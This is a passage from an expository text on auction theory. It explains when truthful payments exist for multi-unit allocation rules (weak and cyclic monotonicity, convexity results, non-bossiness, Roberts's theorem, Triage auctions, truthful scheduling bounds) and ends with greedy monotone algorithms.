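If all three regions are present and the corner $(a, b)$ lies inside the square, the diagonal must pass through it, so $s = a + b$. Suppose instead that $a$ is 50, $b$ is 30 and $s$ is 90. A bidder with values of (53, 33) can't get zero units, because its first value is above 50. It can't get one, because its second value is above 30, and it can't get two, because its total value of 86 is below 90. If $s$ were 70, a bidder with values of (48, 28) would have the same problem, because its total of 76 is too high for zero units, its first value is too low for one, and its second is too low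 for two. Whenever the three lines don't meet, they enclose a triangle of bidders to whom the rule can't assign any quantity.

The coordinates of the meeting point are the unit prices. When $s = 80$, the seller charges 50 for one unit and 80 for two. A bidder does best buying nothing when its first value is below 50 and its total is below 80, which is exactly when the rule gives it no units. The regions where the rule gives one or two units match the bidder's best choice in the same way.

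The second unit is cheaper than the first here, unlike in Vickrey's auction. Weak monotonicity does not require prices to rise from unit to unit. A bidder with values of (45, 40) would turn down a single unit at 50 but buy the pair at 80, and the rule would give it both units.

For more than two units, Bikhchandani and colleagues find each price separately. To find the price of the third unit, they take a bidder who values its first two units as highly as possible and its fourth at nothing, and raise its third value from zero. The price is the value at which the bidder goes from two units to three. If Ann's values can go up to 150, for example, and the efficient rule gives her two units when she reports (150, 150, 79, 0) and three when she reports (150, 150, 81, 0), her third unit costs about 80. They prove that charging the sum of these prices makes honest reporting best for every list of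 values, not just the lists used to find the prices.

The proof handles two complications. Some rules never give out a certain quantity, as when the seller offers all four units as one lot. The proof then merges the units into larger ones and applies the argument to those. A meeting point may also lie on the edge of the square, where bidders with a value of exactly zero can hide the price. The proof reassigns those bidders, which changes the allocation for almost no reports, and shows that the resulting payments also work for the original rule.

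With several bidders, the condition has to hold for each bidder and every set of rival reports. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, give one reason for stating it in terms of the allocation rule rather than prices. If there is only one buyer, any price list that never charges less for more units leads to a truthful rule, in which the buyer takes its favourite quantity. With two or more, each bidder's prices generally depend on the others' reports, and the seller has to check that the bidders never choose more units in total than there are for sale.

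### Three possible bidders

The proof requires that the bidder in the triangle, with values of (53, 33), could exist. If the seller knows that nobody has those values, the rule doesn't have to assign a quantity to them, and the three lines need not meet. Weak monotonicity can then hold even though no payments make the rule truthful.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show this with two units and a bidder whose marginal values are one of three lists:

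| Marginal values | Units the rule gives | Value of one unit | Value of two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (55, 15) | 0 | 55 | 70 |
| (60, 25) | 1 | 60 | 85 |
| (40, 35) | 2 | 40 | 75 |

Every pair passes the test. The bidder who gets one unit values it at 60, while the bidder who gets none values one unit at 55. The bidder who gets two values the second at 35, while the bidder who gets one values a second unit at 25. Two units are worth 75 to the bidder who gets two and 70 to the bidder who gets none.

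No payments can make all of these bidders report truthfully. Suppose the payment for zero units is zero. One unit must then cost at least 55, or the (55, 15) bidder would claim to be the (60, 25) bidder. The second unit must add at least 25, or the (60, 25) bidder would claim to be the (40, 35) bidder. Two units must therefore cost at least 80, but they are worth only 75 to the (40, 35) bidder, who would rather report (55, 15), get no units and pay nothing. Changing the payment for zero units doesn't help, because it shifts all the other payments by the same amount.

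Suitable payments exist for any two of the three bidders. With only the (55, 15) and (40, 35) bidders, for instance, the seller could charge 72 for two units. Adding the (60, 25) bidder makes this impossible because it links the price of two units to the price of one.

If the marginal values could also be (53, 24), the rule couldn't be extended to them without breaking weak monotonicity. If it gives this bidder nothing, it conflicts with the (40, 35) bidder, who gets two units despite valuing them at 75 in total instead of 77. If it gives one unit, it conflicts with the (55, 15) bidder, who gets none despite valuing the first unit at 55 instead of 53. If it gives two, it conflicts with the (60, 25) bidder, who gets only one despite valuing the second at 25 instead of 24.

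A connected set of possible lists is not enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues extend the rule to a case where the bidder's values can be anywhere on the sides of the triangle whose corners are the three lists, but not inside it. The bidder gets zero units on the side from (55, 15) to (40, 35), one on the side from (60, 25) to (55, 15), and two on the side from (40, 35) to (60, 25). The quantity at each corner stays the same, and the extended rule is also weakly monotone.

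Following the bidder's utility around the triangle shows why the rule can't be truthful. Under truthful payments, utility changes along a side only because the value of the units the bidder holds changes. On the direct route from (55, 15) to (40, 35), the bidder holds nothing, so its utility stays the same. On the route through (60, 25), it first holds one unit, whose value rises by 5, and then two units, whose value falls by 10. Its utility would therefore end up 5 lower on this route than on the direct one, which is impossible because both routes start at the same list and end at the same list.

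### Cyclic monotonicity

The failure involves all three bidders at once, so no test of pairs can detect it. The bidders' values for their own allocations add up to 0 + 60 + 75 = 135. If the (55, 15) bidder instead gets the single unit, the (60, 25) bidder gets the pair and the (40, 35) bidder gets nothing, the total rises to 55 + 85 + 0 = 140.

In 1987, the economist Jean-Charles Rochet showed that truthful payments exist exactly when passing allocations round in this way never raises the total. The condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. For every finite sequence of lists $v^1, \dots, v^m$, with $v^{m+1} = v^1$ to close the cycle, it requires

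$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[ V^j\big(x(v^j)\big) - V^j\big(x(v^{j+1})\big) \Big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $V^j$ gives the bidder's total values under the list $v^j$, and $x(v^j)$ is the number of units that list wins. With $m = 2$, the bidders simply swap allocations, and the condition is weak monotonicity.

Cyclic monotonicity is necessary because no bidder on the cycle may gain by sending the next bidder's report. When we add up these requirements, each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments cancel and leave the inequality above.

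For the other direction, Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, treat the payments as distances in a network. Each quantity the bidder can get is a point. The length of the arrow from $k$ to $k'$ is

$$\ell(k, k') = \inf\,\big\{\, V(k') - V(k) \;:\; \text{the list } v \text{ wins } k' \text{ units} \,\big\},$$

which is the most the seller can add to the payment for $k$ without making some bidder who should get $k'$ prefer $k$. Truthful payments are numbers $P(k)$ that satisfy $P(k') \le P(k) + \ell(k, k')$ for every arrow.

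Let $P(k)$ be the length of the shortest path from 0 to $k$. One way to reach $k'$ is to take the shortest path to $k$ and then the arrow from $k$ to $k'$, so $P(k') \le P(k) + \ell(k, k')$ and all the inequalities hold. This construction fails only if some cycle has negative length, because going round it repeatedly would shorten paths without limit.

With diminishing values and the efficient rule, the arrow from 0 to 1 in Ann's network has length 50, and the arrow from 1 to 2 has length 60. The direct arrow from 0 to 2 has length 120, because anyone who wins a second unit at 60 must value the first at 60 or more. The shortest path to 2 goes through 1 and has length 110, which is Ann's payment in Vickrey's auction. In the example with three bidders, the arrow from 0 to 2 has length 75, the one from 2 to 1 has length −25, and the one from 1 to 0 has length −55. These arrows form a cycle of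 length −5, the same shortfall as before.

Cyclic monotonicity is harder to check than weak monotonicity. With four units there are five possible quantities, which form 10 pairs but 84 cycles, counting the pairs and both directions of each longer cycle. It is therefore useful to know when checking the pairs is enough. Checking the pairs is always enough with one private number, because if bidders with higher values get larger quantities, reassigning the quantities among them cannot raise the total. This is why Myerson's theorem needs only own monotonicity.

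Rochet's condition assumes that a bidder's utility is its value minus its payment. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, drop this assumption, so a large payment can change what further units are worth to the bidder. They track the bidder's surplus through a chain of misreports, instead of summing value differences, and require that no chain leading back to the start leaves the bidder strictly better off. The result holds if money can compensate a bidder for any change of outcome.

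### When checking pairs is enough

The 2006 paper combined the work of two groups, one on identical units and one on auctions of different objects. For identical units, it proves that weak monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary if each marginal value can be anything from zero up to some limit. It proves the same if marginal values must diminish but can otherwise vary freely within the limits. A small change in the proof covers bidders whose marginal values always increase. For different objects, weak monotonicity is sufficient if the bidder can have any values for which a larger set of objects is never worth less than a smaller one inside it.

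Weak monotonicity is a stronger condition when more lists of marginal values are possible, because it must hold for more pairs of lists. Requiring diminishing values excludes some bidders who could expose a bad rule, such as one with values of (20, 70). The result for diminishing values is therefore harder to prove than the one for unrestricted marginal values.

Gui and colleagues use their network to prove the case of diminishing values. They suppose that every pair passes the test but some longer cycle has negative length, and then construct a diminishing list to which the rule can't assign any quantity. The (53, 24) bidder has the same role in the three-bidder example. The main difficulty is ensuring that the constructed list is diminishing.

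In 2005, Saks and Yu proved that weak monotonicity is sufficient whenever the rule has finitely many outcomes and the set of possible lists is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two possible lists is also possible. This result covers all the cases above. Lists with diminishing values form a convex set, because an average of two diminishing lists is also diminishing. The filled-in triangle is also convex, but the set of its three corners is not, and neither are its three sides taken together.

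*Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability*, by Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, gives a shorter proof. Each quantity has a region of lists for which it passes all the pairwise tests. If all these regions share a point, every cycle has nonnegative length, and the point gives the payments, as in the picture for two units. If they don't, a straight cut can divide the set of lists into two convex pieces, each simpler because the rule uses fewer quantities there or because fewer of the regions overlap. Repeating the cuts eventually leaves only pieces on which truthful payments exist. To join two pieces, the proof adds a constant to the payments on one of them so that the bidder's utility agrees along the cut. A straight line from a list in one piece to a list in the other crosses the cut, and since weak monotonicity holds along the whole line, the bidder gains nothing by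 reporting a list from the other piece.

Convexity is also close to necessary. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, allow rules that choose from a finite number of lotteries. They prove that if bidders have at least two private numbers and the set of possible lists is not convex, even after adding its boundary, then some weakly monotone rule of this kind has no truthful payments. (This is their result as it applies to an auction, where getting nothing is always worth zero.)

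For two private numbers, Ashlagi and colleagues build such a rule around a triangular hole. Setting $a$ at 57, $b$ at 30 and $s$ at 72 in the earlier boundary lines makes a similar hole, with corners at (57, 15), (42, 30) and (57, 30). If no bidder's values can lie inside it, the rule can assign a quantity to every bidder without violating weak monotonicity. But it gives zero units to the (55, 15) bidder, one to the (60, 25) bidder and two to the (40, 35) bidder, and no payments can make all three honest. Ashlagi and colleagues show how to fit a hole of this kind into any gap in a non-convex set. With three or more private numbers, they need a more elaborate construction, because the lists surrounding a gap can be connected in ways that rule out the triangular hole.

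For two kinds of bidder, the set of possible valuations is not convex. The first kind wants a fixed quantity that only the bidder knows. Averaging "one unit, worth 100" and "two units, worth 165" gives a value of 50 for one unit and 82.5 for a second, which does not describe a bidder who wants a fixed quantity. The second kind has valuations over different goods that satisfy gross substitutes. With identical units, the set of gross substitutes valuations is convex, because gross substitutes is then the same as diminishing marginal values if each unit has its own price. Ashlagi and colleagues add that weak monotonicity can still be sufficient for rules without lotteries on some non-convex sets, and that a particular weakly monotone rule may have truthful payments even where others do not.

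The theorem also extends to bidders whose values depend on their private numbers in more complicated ways. *Convex Choice* (2024) shows that weak monotonicity remains sufficient if the difference in value between any two outcomes moves in only one direction along every straight line of private numbers. *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* covers values that are any continuous function of the private numbers. When the set of private numbers is convex and there are finitely many outcomes, truthful payments exist for the whole set if they exist on each straight line separately. With infinitely many outcomes, one has to check every two-dimensional convex part instead of every line.

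### Rules with infinitely many lotteries

Even on a convex set, weak monotonicity can fail to be sufficient if a rule uses infinitely many different lotteries. The 2006 supplement gives an example with two identical units and one buyer, whose marginal values can each be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer gets at least one unit with probability $g_1$ and both units with probability $g_2$, where

$$g_1(v) = \frac{v_1 + 2v_2}{3}, \qquad g_2(v) = \frac{v_2}{3}.$$

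For lotteries, weak monotonicity compares expected values. If the buyer's marginal values change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the condition is that $d_1$ times the change in $g_1$, plus $d_2$ times the change in $g_2$, must not be negative. Here this sum is

$$\frac{d_1(d_1 + 2d_2) + d_2^2}{3} = \frac{(d_1 + d_2)^2}{3},$$

which is never negative, so every pair of reports passes.

But the buyer's utility again depends on the route. Under truthful payments, it must rise at the rate $g_1$ as the first value rises and at the rate $g_2$ as the second value rises. Suppose both values go from 0 to 1. If the first value rises before the second, each step adds 1/6 to the buyer's utility, for a total of 1/3. If the second value rises first, that step still adds 1/6, but $g_1$ is then much larger because the second value is already 1. Raising the first value therefore adds 5/6, for a total of 1. No payments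 can produce both totals. The supplement makes the same point: $g_1$ depends on $v_2$ but $g_2$ doesn't depend on $v_1$, so the two can't be the slopes of a single utility function.

The problem is the number of lotteries, not randomness, since Ashlagi and colleagues' result allows any finite number of lotteries on a convex set. In this example, every report gets its own lottery, so there are no regions with straight boundaries, and the argument that finds prices where regions meet does not apply.

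The same difficulty arises without any deliberate randomness if honesty only has to be best on average, as in Myerson's setting. For a bidder who doesn't know its rivals' values, each possible report leads to a lottery over quantities, and there may be infinitely many of these lotteries. Müller, Perea and Wolf show in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* that if the set of possible lists is convex and values are linear in the private numbers, truthful payments exist exactly when the rule is weakly monotone on average and the change in utility between any two lists is the same along every route. The second condition always holds with one private number, because every route between two values runs along the same line.

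## What truthfulness does and does not say about rivals

Weak monotonicity restricts only how a bidder's own allocation changes when that bidder's report changes. It does not restrict how the seller divides the remaining units among the others. An extreme case is the earlier rule from Mu'alem and Nisan, which they call the XOR algorithm, where bidder $i$'s report can determine which of two rivals wins. With Ann as bidder $i$ and $Y = 50$, the lot passes from Bo to Cy when her value rises from 40 to 60, although she loses both times.

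The same thing can happen with several units. Suppose Ann can buy as many of the four units as she likes at 62 each, and the rest go free of charge to Bo if her first value is below 110 and to Cy otherwise. When her values are (100, 65, 30, 10), she buys two units and Bo gets the other two. If her first value rises to 120, she still buys two, but Cy gets the others. Nobody can gain by lying, because Ann's report doesn't change her prices, and Bo's and Cy's reports have no effect.

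In a truthful auction, the limited supply is the only necessary link between one bidder's units and another's. Dobzinski and Nisan remark that weak monotonicity is defined from a single bidder's point of view, so it is not specific enough to describe a whole truthful auction.

### Non-bossiness

Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein gave a name in 1981 to the condition that excludes the XOR rule. An allocation rule is *non-bossy* if a bidder can't change what others get without changing what it gets itself. In symbols, for every bidder $i$ and all reports,

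$$x_i(v_i', v_{-i}) = x_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; x_j(v_i', v_{-i}) = x_j(v_i, v_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The efficient rule is non-bossy if the seller breaks ties in a fixed order, because Ann's report affects Bo and Cy only through the number of units she leaves them. Some versions of non-bossiness also cover payments, and Vickrey's auction doesn't satisfy those. If Ann's third value rises from 30 to 55, she still wins two units for 110, but Bo's payment rises by 5 because he now displaces her bid of 55 instead of Cy's bid of 50.

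Non-bossiness does not imply rival monotonicity. In the earlier example where bidder A wants only a pair, an efficient seller gives C a unit when B's value rises from 6 to 8. This violates rival monotonicity, but non-bossiness allows it because B's own allocation changes too. Rival monotonicity does imply non-bossiness if each bidder has one private number and every unit always sells. Any two different reports from Ann can then be ranked. If she wins the same number of units with both, no rival gains under the higher report, and because the rivals' total is unchanged, none loses either.

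Another way to try to constrain what rivals receive is to impose stronger incentive conditions. In *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, Tierney (2022) requires that no two bidders can both gain from a joint lie, that the rule does not favour bidders by name, and that each bidder's welfare changes continuously with the reports. If the bidders' possible preferences are varied enough, the seller can then choose only which packages of goods to hand out, and must assign them to bidders so as to maximise total value.

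The XOR rule passes the test for pairs. Cy would gain if Ann reported 60 instead of 40, but Ann would gain nothing. She might agree for a bribe, but Tierney's condition does not cover side payments. The rule fails the other two requirements because it treats the bidders differently by name, and Cy's welfare jumps when Ann's report reaches 50.

### Two bidders and no unsold units

If Ann and Bo are the only bidders and the auction always sells every unit, Ann can't change Bo's allocation without changing her own, so the rule is non-bossy.

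The two bidders' incentives also restrict each other. If a small rise in Ann's value would take her from two units to three, the same rise must take Bo from two to one. Bo's reports haven't changed, so the rise in Ann's value must have changed his prices just enough to make him give up the unit. Ann's prices, which depend on Bo's values, and Bo's prices, which depend on hers, must therefore make the unit change hands at the same values. With three bidders, a unit that Ann gives up could go to either of the others, and her incentives don't determine which.

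Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2003) used this difference in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* to extend a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 for social choices in general.

### Roberts's theorem

An *affine maximiser* is a rule that gives each bidder a weight $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and each allocation a fixed bonus $\beta_x$, and picks from a fixed set of allocations the one with the highest score

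$$\sum_i \alpha_i V_i(x_i) + \beta_x.$$

With equal weights, no bonuses and all allocations allowed, this is the efficient rule. If the seller gives Cy a weight of 1.4 and the others a weight of 1, Cy's bids of 80 and 50 count as 112 and 70, so Cy wins a second unit and Ann loses one. If the seller instead adds a bonus of 10 to every division in which Bo gets two units, Ann's second unit goes to Bo.

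All these rules are truthful with suitable payments. The seller charges bidder $i$ an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the rest of the score divided by $\alpha_i$:

$$p_i = h_i(v_{-i}) - \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_j V_j(x_j) + \beta_x\Big].$$

The bidder's utility is then the total score divided by $\alpha_i$, minus $h_i$, so honesty is best for the same reason as with Vickrey's payments. (A bidder with a weight of zero has no influence and needs no payments.)

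Roberts proved that affine maximisers are the only truthful rules if the rule can choose at least three outcomes and each person's values for the outcomes can be any numbers. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is also truthful, but it is not an affine maximiser because it ignores how strongly people feel.

Roberts's theorem also requires that people could place any value on any outcome. Auctions don't meet this requirement, because a bidder who cares only about its own units must value two outcomes equally if they differ only in what others receive.

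This also makes the condition at the centre of Roberts's proof, *positive association of differences*, vacuous. The condition requires a rule that chooses outcome $x$ to choose it again if every person's value for $x$ rises by strictly more than their value for any other outcome. In an auction with three bidders, values can never change in this way. If $x$ gives Ann two units and Bo and Cy one each, Ann's value for $x$ always changes by the same amount as her value for the division that gives her and Cy two units each. Whichever division $x$ is, some bidder's value for it changes by the same amount as their value for another division. The condition therefore never applies, so every allocation rule satisfies it, truthful or not.

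### Strong monotonicity and irrelevant alternatives

Lavi and colleagues replaced Roberts's condition with one that still restricts auctions. *Strong monotonicity* is weak monotonicity with a strict inequality, and it applies whenever any part of the allocation changes. If bidder $i$'s total values change from $V_i$ to $V_i'$ and the allocation changes from $x$ to $x'$, then

$$V_i'(x_i') - V_i(x_i') \;>\; V_i'(x_i) - V_i(x_i).$$

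The XOR rule violates this condition. When Ann's report rises from 40 to 60, the winner changes, but she gets nothing either way, so both sides of the condition are zero. Strong monotonicity implies non-bossiness because the two sides are equal whenever a bidder's own quantity stays the same.

For truthful rules, strong monotonicity is equivalent to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This condition requires that if a rule chooses $x$ for one set of reports and $y$ for another, at least one bidder's difference in value between $x$ and $y$ must differ between the two sets of reports. A change only in bidders' values for other allocations therefore can't switch the choice from $x$ to $y$.

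A truthful rule that violates strong monotonicity also violates independence. Under such a rule, some bidder's new report changes the allocation even though its values for the old and new allocations changed by the same amount. This violates independence because the difference between those two values is the same as before for every bidder.

For the other direction, suppose a strongly monotone rule chooses $x$ under the value functions $V_i$ and $y$ under $U_i$, although no bidder's difference between $x$ and $y$ has changed. Give each bidder a third value function,

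$$W_i(k) = \min\big\{V_i(k) + c_i,\; U_i(k) + d_i\big\} \quad \text{for } k \ge 1,$$

with $W_i(0) = 0$. The constants are not negative, and they make the two expressions equal at $x_i$. They are then equal at $y_i$ as well. (Both constants are zero for a bidder who gets nothing in $x$ or in $y$.) When bidder $i$ switches from $V_i$ to $W_i$, its value for $x$ rises by $c_i$, and its value for any other allocation rises by at most $c_i$. Under strong monotonicity, the rule would move to another allocation only if that one had gained strictly more. So it keeps choosing $x$ as the bidders switch one after another. Starting from the $U_i$, it keeps choosing $y$ for the same reason. It would have to choose both $x$ and $y$ for the same reports, which is impossible.

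With two bidders and no unsold units, every truthful rule is strongly monotone apart from ties. The allocation can then change only if Ann's own quantity changes. When it does, weak monotonicity gives the inequality, which can hold with equality only if she is indifferent between the two quantities both before and after her values change. With a third bidder, strong monotonicity is an extra assumption.

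Lavi and colleagues conclude that a truthful auction that satisfies independence must be an "almost affine maximiser", meaning that it agrees with some affine maximiser once all the bidders' values are large enough, but may differ from it when values are small. Their result also requires that every bidder can win everything by bidding high enough, and that the rule is not degenerate, as it would be if the seller only ever sold the goods as a single lot. Such a seller could give the lot to Ann if her value for it exceeds the square of Bo's, and otherwise to Bo. This rule is truthful when the winner pays their critical value, but it is not an affine maximiser even for very large values.

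Even an affine maximiser can violate rival monotonicity when marginal values diminish. Suppose the seller has two units and allows only two allocations, both units to Bo or one each to Ann and Cy. Bo's marginal values are 10 and 9, and Cy values a unit at 8. If Ann's value for a unit rises from 10 to 12, the total value of the second allocation rises from 18 to 20, exceeding the first allocation's 19, so Ann and Cy each gain a unit.

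### Triage auctions

The result for two bidders supported a conjecture that affine maximisers were essentially the only useful truthful auctions. Dobzinski and Nisan found, to their surprise, that the conjecture fails once the seller may leave units unsold. Their *Triage auctions* for two bidders are truthful and can get arbitrarily close to the maximum total value, but they are not affine maximisers.

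A Triage auction has a weight $w > 0$ and two thresholds $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, each between 0 and 1, that add up to at least 1. With two units for sale, Bo's prices depend on Ann's total values, $A_1$ for one unit and $A_2$ for two.

| Ann's ratio $A_1/A_2$ | Bo's price for one unit | Bo's price for two units |
|---|---|---|
| At most $1 - \theta_B$ | $w\,\theta_B A_2$ | $w A_2$ |
| Between $1 - \theta_B$ and $\theta_A$ | $w\,(A_2 - A_1)$ | $w A_2$ |
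| Above $\theta_A$ | $w\,A_1 (1 - \theta_A)/\theta_A$ | $w A_1/\theta_A$ |

Ann's prices come from Bo's values in the same way, with the thresholds swapped and $1/w$ in place of $w$. When $w = 1$, the middle row has Vickrey's prices. If Ann has strong complements, her ratio is low and a single unit is cheaper for Bo than in Vickrey's auction. If a second unit adds little to her first, her ratio is high and the auction raises both of Bo's prices by the same amount.

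The auction is truthful because each bidder chooses from prices it can't influence. It is harder to prove that Ann and Bo never want more than two units between them. When $w = 1$, the best possible total is at most $\max(1/\theta_A, 1/\theta_B)$ times the auction's total. Setting both thresholds to $1/(1+\epsilon)$ therefore guarantees a factor of $1 + \epsilon$, and setting both to 1 gives Vickrey's auction. Dobzinski and Nisan prove the same guarantee for any number of units.

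Take $w = 1$ and both thresholds equal to 0.8, which guarantees a factor of 1.25. Bo wants one unit and values it at 20. Ann's first value is either 70 or 90, and her second is 10.

| Ann's marginal values | Ann's prices for one and two | Ann takes | Bo's prices for one and two | Bo takes | Total value | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 10) | 5 and 25 | 1 | 17.50 and 87.50 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
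| (90, 10) | 5 and 25 | 1 | 22.50 and 112.50 | 0 | 90 | 110 |

When Ann's first value rises, she still gets one unit, but Bo loses his and nobody gets it. The rule is therefore bossy even with two bidders. It also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two outcomes differ only in whether Bo gets a unit, which is worth 20 to him and nothing to Ann both before and after the rise, yet the choice between them changes. In an affine maximiser, the rise would add the same amount to both outcomes' scores and leave their order unchanged.

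The loss in total value stays within the guarantee. Bo misses out only if his bid is below a quarter of Ann's first value, so in this example the lost value is at most a quarter of the value the auction achieves.

Two-unit Triage auctions do satisfy rival monotonicity, apart from ties. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be Ann's marginal values, and again let $w = 1$ and both thresholds be 0.8. When Ann's ratio is low, Bo pays $0.8(a_1 + a_2)$ for a first unit and another $0.2(a_1 + a_2)$ for a second. These prices are $a_2$ and $a_1$ when her ratio is in the middle range, and $0.25a_1$ and $a_1$ when it is high. None of the prices falls when Ann's marginal values rise, and none jumps where two ranges meet, so a rise in her values never makes Bo want more units. A rule can therefore be bossy and still never help a rival, as long as the units that rivals lose can go unsold.

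With two units and two bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that Triage auctions are the only *scalable* truthful auctions that guarantee a factor below 2. An auction is scalable if multiplying all values by the same positive number doesn't change the allocation. They thought the scalability assumption was unnecessary but could not remove it. They also describe two other families of truthful auctions that are not affine maximisers, but neither guarantees a factor better than 2.

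The proof works with prices instead of the allocation and uses the guarantee on total value to connect the two bidders. For example, suppose Ann and Bo each want only the pair, worth $a$ to her and $b$ to him. By scalability, Bo's price is $wa$ and Ann's is $cb$ for some constants $w$ and $c$. If $wc$ were below 1, there would be values with $b > wa$ and $a > cb$, and both would buy the pair, although there is only one. If $wc$ were above 1, there would be values at which neither would buy it, and the total value would be zero, which the guarantee rules out. So $c$ must equal $1/w$. Feasibility and the guarantee together play the role that the sale of every unit played in the earlier theorem.

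For more than two units, the characterisation is partial. When both bidders value a single unit at nothing and $K-1$ units no more highly than $K-2$, any scalable truthful auction with a factor below 2 must choose the division with the highest weighted total value. Finding that division can be as hard as finding the efficient one.

Limits on truthful auctions with more than two bidders are newer. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) proves such a limit for three bidders and non-identical goods. It also describes a simpler version of the proof that has a gap. The result concerns how much bidders have to communicate, not which rules are truthful.

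### Two machines for each task

The same difficulty with rivals delayed the solution of a well-known scheduling problem. In this problem, $n$ machines must process a set of tasks, and each machine's owner privately knows how long the machine would take on each task. The owner's utility is its payment minus the machine's processing time. The scheduler, who takes the seller's place, wants to minimise the *makespan*, the time when the last machine finishes.

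Giving each task to the fastest machine, with Vickrey's payments, is truthful but can take almost $n$ times as long as necessary. If one machine needs an hour for each of $n$ tasks and the others need slightly more, the first machine gets all the tasks and works for $n$ hours, although the machines could have finished in little over an hour by sharing them. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured in 1999 that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a better factor than $n$. Over two decades, the proven lower bound rose only from 2 to 3, and then to about $\sqrt{n}$. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) then proved the full conjecture.

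A standard tool in such proofs follows from weak monotonicity. Suppose machine 1 has task $a$, machine 2 has task $b$ and machine 3 has task $c$. If machine 1 becomes faster at $a$ and slower at $b$ and $c$, it keeps $a$ and gets neither $b$ nor $c$. But machines 2 and 3 could swap $b$ and $c$. Christodoulou and colleagues call this "a major obstacle in multi-player settings".

They avoid it by using tasks that only two machines can reasonably do. The other machines would take so long that any rule with a factor of at most $n$ must give the task to one of these two, as with two bidders and no unsold units. The machines are the points of a network, and each task is a line between two of them. One machine's threshold for a task also determines the other's. If machine 1 keeps a task up to a time of 3 when machine 2 needs 5, then machine 2 keeps it up to a time of 5 when machine 1 needs 3.

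The proof uses a *star*, in which one central machine shares a task with each of the $n - 1$ others. Each of the others would take about $z$ to do its task. The central machine's thresholds for these tasks must add up to at least about $(n-1)z$, and it must keep all the tasks even when its times rise almost to all the thresholds at once. It then works for about $(n-1)z$, although the other machines could have finished in about $z$ by doing one task each. Adding a task that takes $z$ and that only the central machine can do raises the factor to $n$. Most of the proof shows that every truthful rule with a bounded factor has such a star if each pair of machines shares enough tasks.

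Lotteries can reduce the factor, but only by about half. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (September 2026) that the factor must still grow in proportion to $n$ if the rule is drawn at random from a finite or countable list of deterministic truthful rules. Their proof uses networks with two machines per task for the same reason the 2023 proof did. In November, three papers raised the lower bound to $(n+1)/2$, including for rules under which honesty is best only on average.

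The new bound again comes from a star. If two machines are equally fast at a task and the rule treats them alike, each gets the task half the time. A central machine that shares one such task with each of the $n-1$ others, and has one task of its own, does $1 + (n-1)/2 = (n+1)/2$ tasks on average, although each machine could have done just one. But a rule could use the other tasks to identify the central machine and give it less. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, shows how to turn any truthful rule with a bounded factor into a limiting one in which a machine's chance of getting a task depends only on the times for that task. Li also gives a rule that achieves $(n+1)/2$ exactly for seven or more machines.

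In *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) use a proof step that depends on the incentives of both machines competing for the same two tasks and has no counterpart for a single machine. They developed the proof with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6.

In *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) control the interactions between tasks without first limiting each task to two machines. They measure how a group of tasks jointly affects the share of each task that a machine gets, beyond the effects of smaller groups. Since every task must be done in full, these effects add up to zero across the machines, which gives one equation for each task in the group. Truthfulness ties all of a machine's shares to a single utility function, so each machine has only one unknown function. If the group has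 at least $n$ tasks, these equations force every unknown to zero, after an averaging step that removes the influence of tasks some machine can do in zero time. So only groups of fewer than $n$ tasks can interact, and these are too small for the rule to identify the central machine when each task in the star is replaced by many small ones.

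## Making fast allocation algorithms monotone

A seller can't rely on searching for a market-clearing price when bidders want fixed quantities. Suppose everyone knows that bidder $j$ wants exactly $q_j$ units, and bidder $j$ bids $v_j$ for them. The seller has to choose the most valuable set of bids that asks for at most $K$ units, which is the knapsack problem. With 40 bidders there are about a trillion possible sets. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of bidders and the number of digits in $K$.

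Fast methods can get close to the highest total value, but Vickrey's payments don't generally make truthful bidding the best strategy under them. Suppose there are ten units for sale, Ann bids 2 for one unit, and Bo bids 10 for all ten. A seller who accepts bids in order of value per unit starts with Ann, which leaves nine units, too few for Bo. Vickrey's formula charges Ann the 10 in value that Bo would have received without her. She would pay 10 for a unit worth 2 to her, so she would do better to bid nothing.

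Charging critical values solves this problem if the allocation rule is monotone. Ann ranks ahead of Bo whenever she bids more than 1, so she pays 1. The seller therefore needs a fast algorithm under which a winner who raises their bid still wins.

Combining two monotone rules can easily produce one that isn't monotone. In an example from Mu'alem and Nisan, bids are whole numbers, and the highest bidder wins if the sum of all bids is even, while bidder 1 wins if it is odd. Suppose Ann is bidder 1 and bids 3, and Bo bids 5. The sum is 8, so Bo wins. If he raises his bid to 6, the sum is 9 and Ann wins. Practical algorithms round numbers and choose between procedures, and both steps can also break monotonicity.

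### Greedy rules

Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham showed in 1999 that greedy rules are monotone. Under a greedy rule, the seller ranks the bids and accepts, in that order, each one that still fits. The ranking can use the bid itself, the bid per unit $v_j/q_j$, or any other score that never falls when the bid rises.

Suppose Ann wins and then raises her bid. She moves up the list or stays where she is. The bids now ahead of hers were all ahead of it before, in the same order, so the seller treats them as before. When the seller reaches Ann, at least as many units are left as the first time, so her bid still fits.

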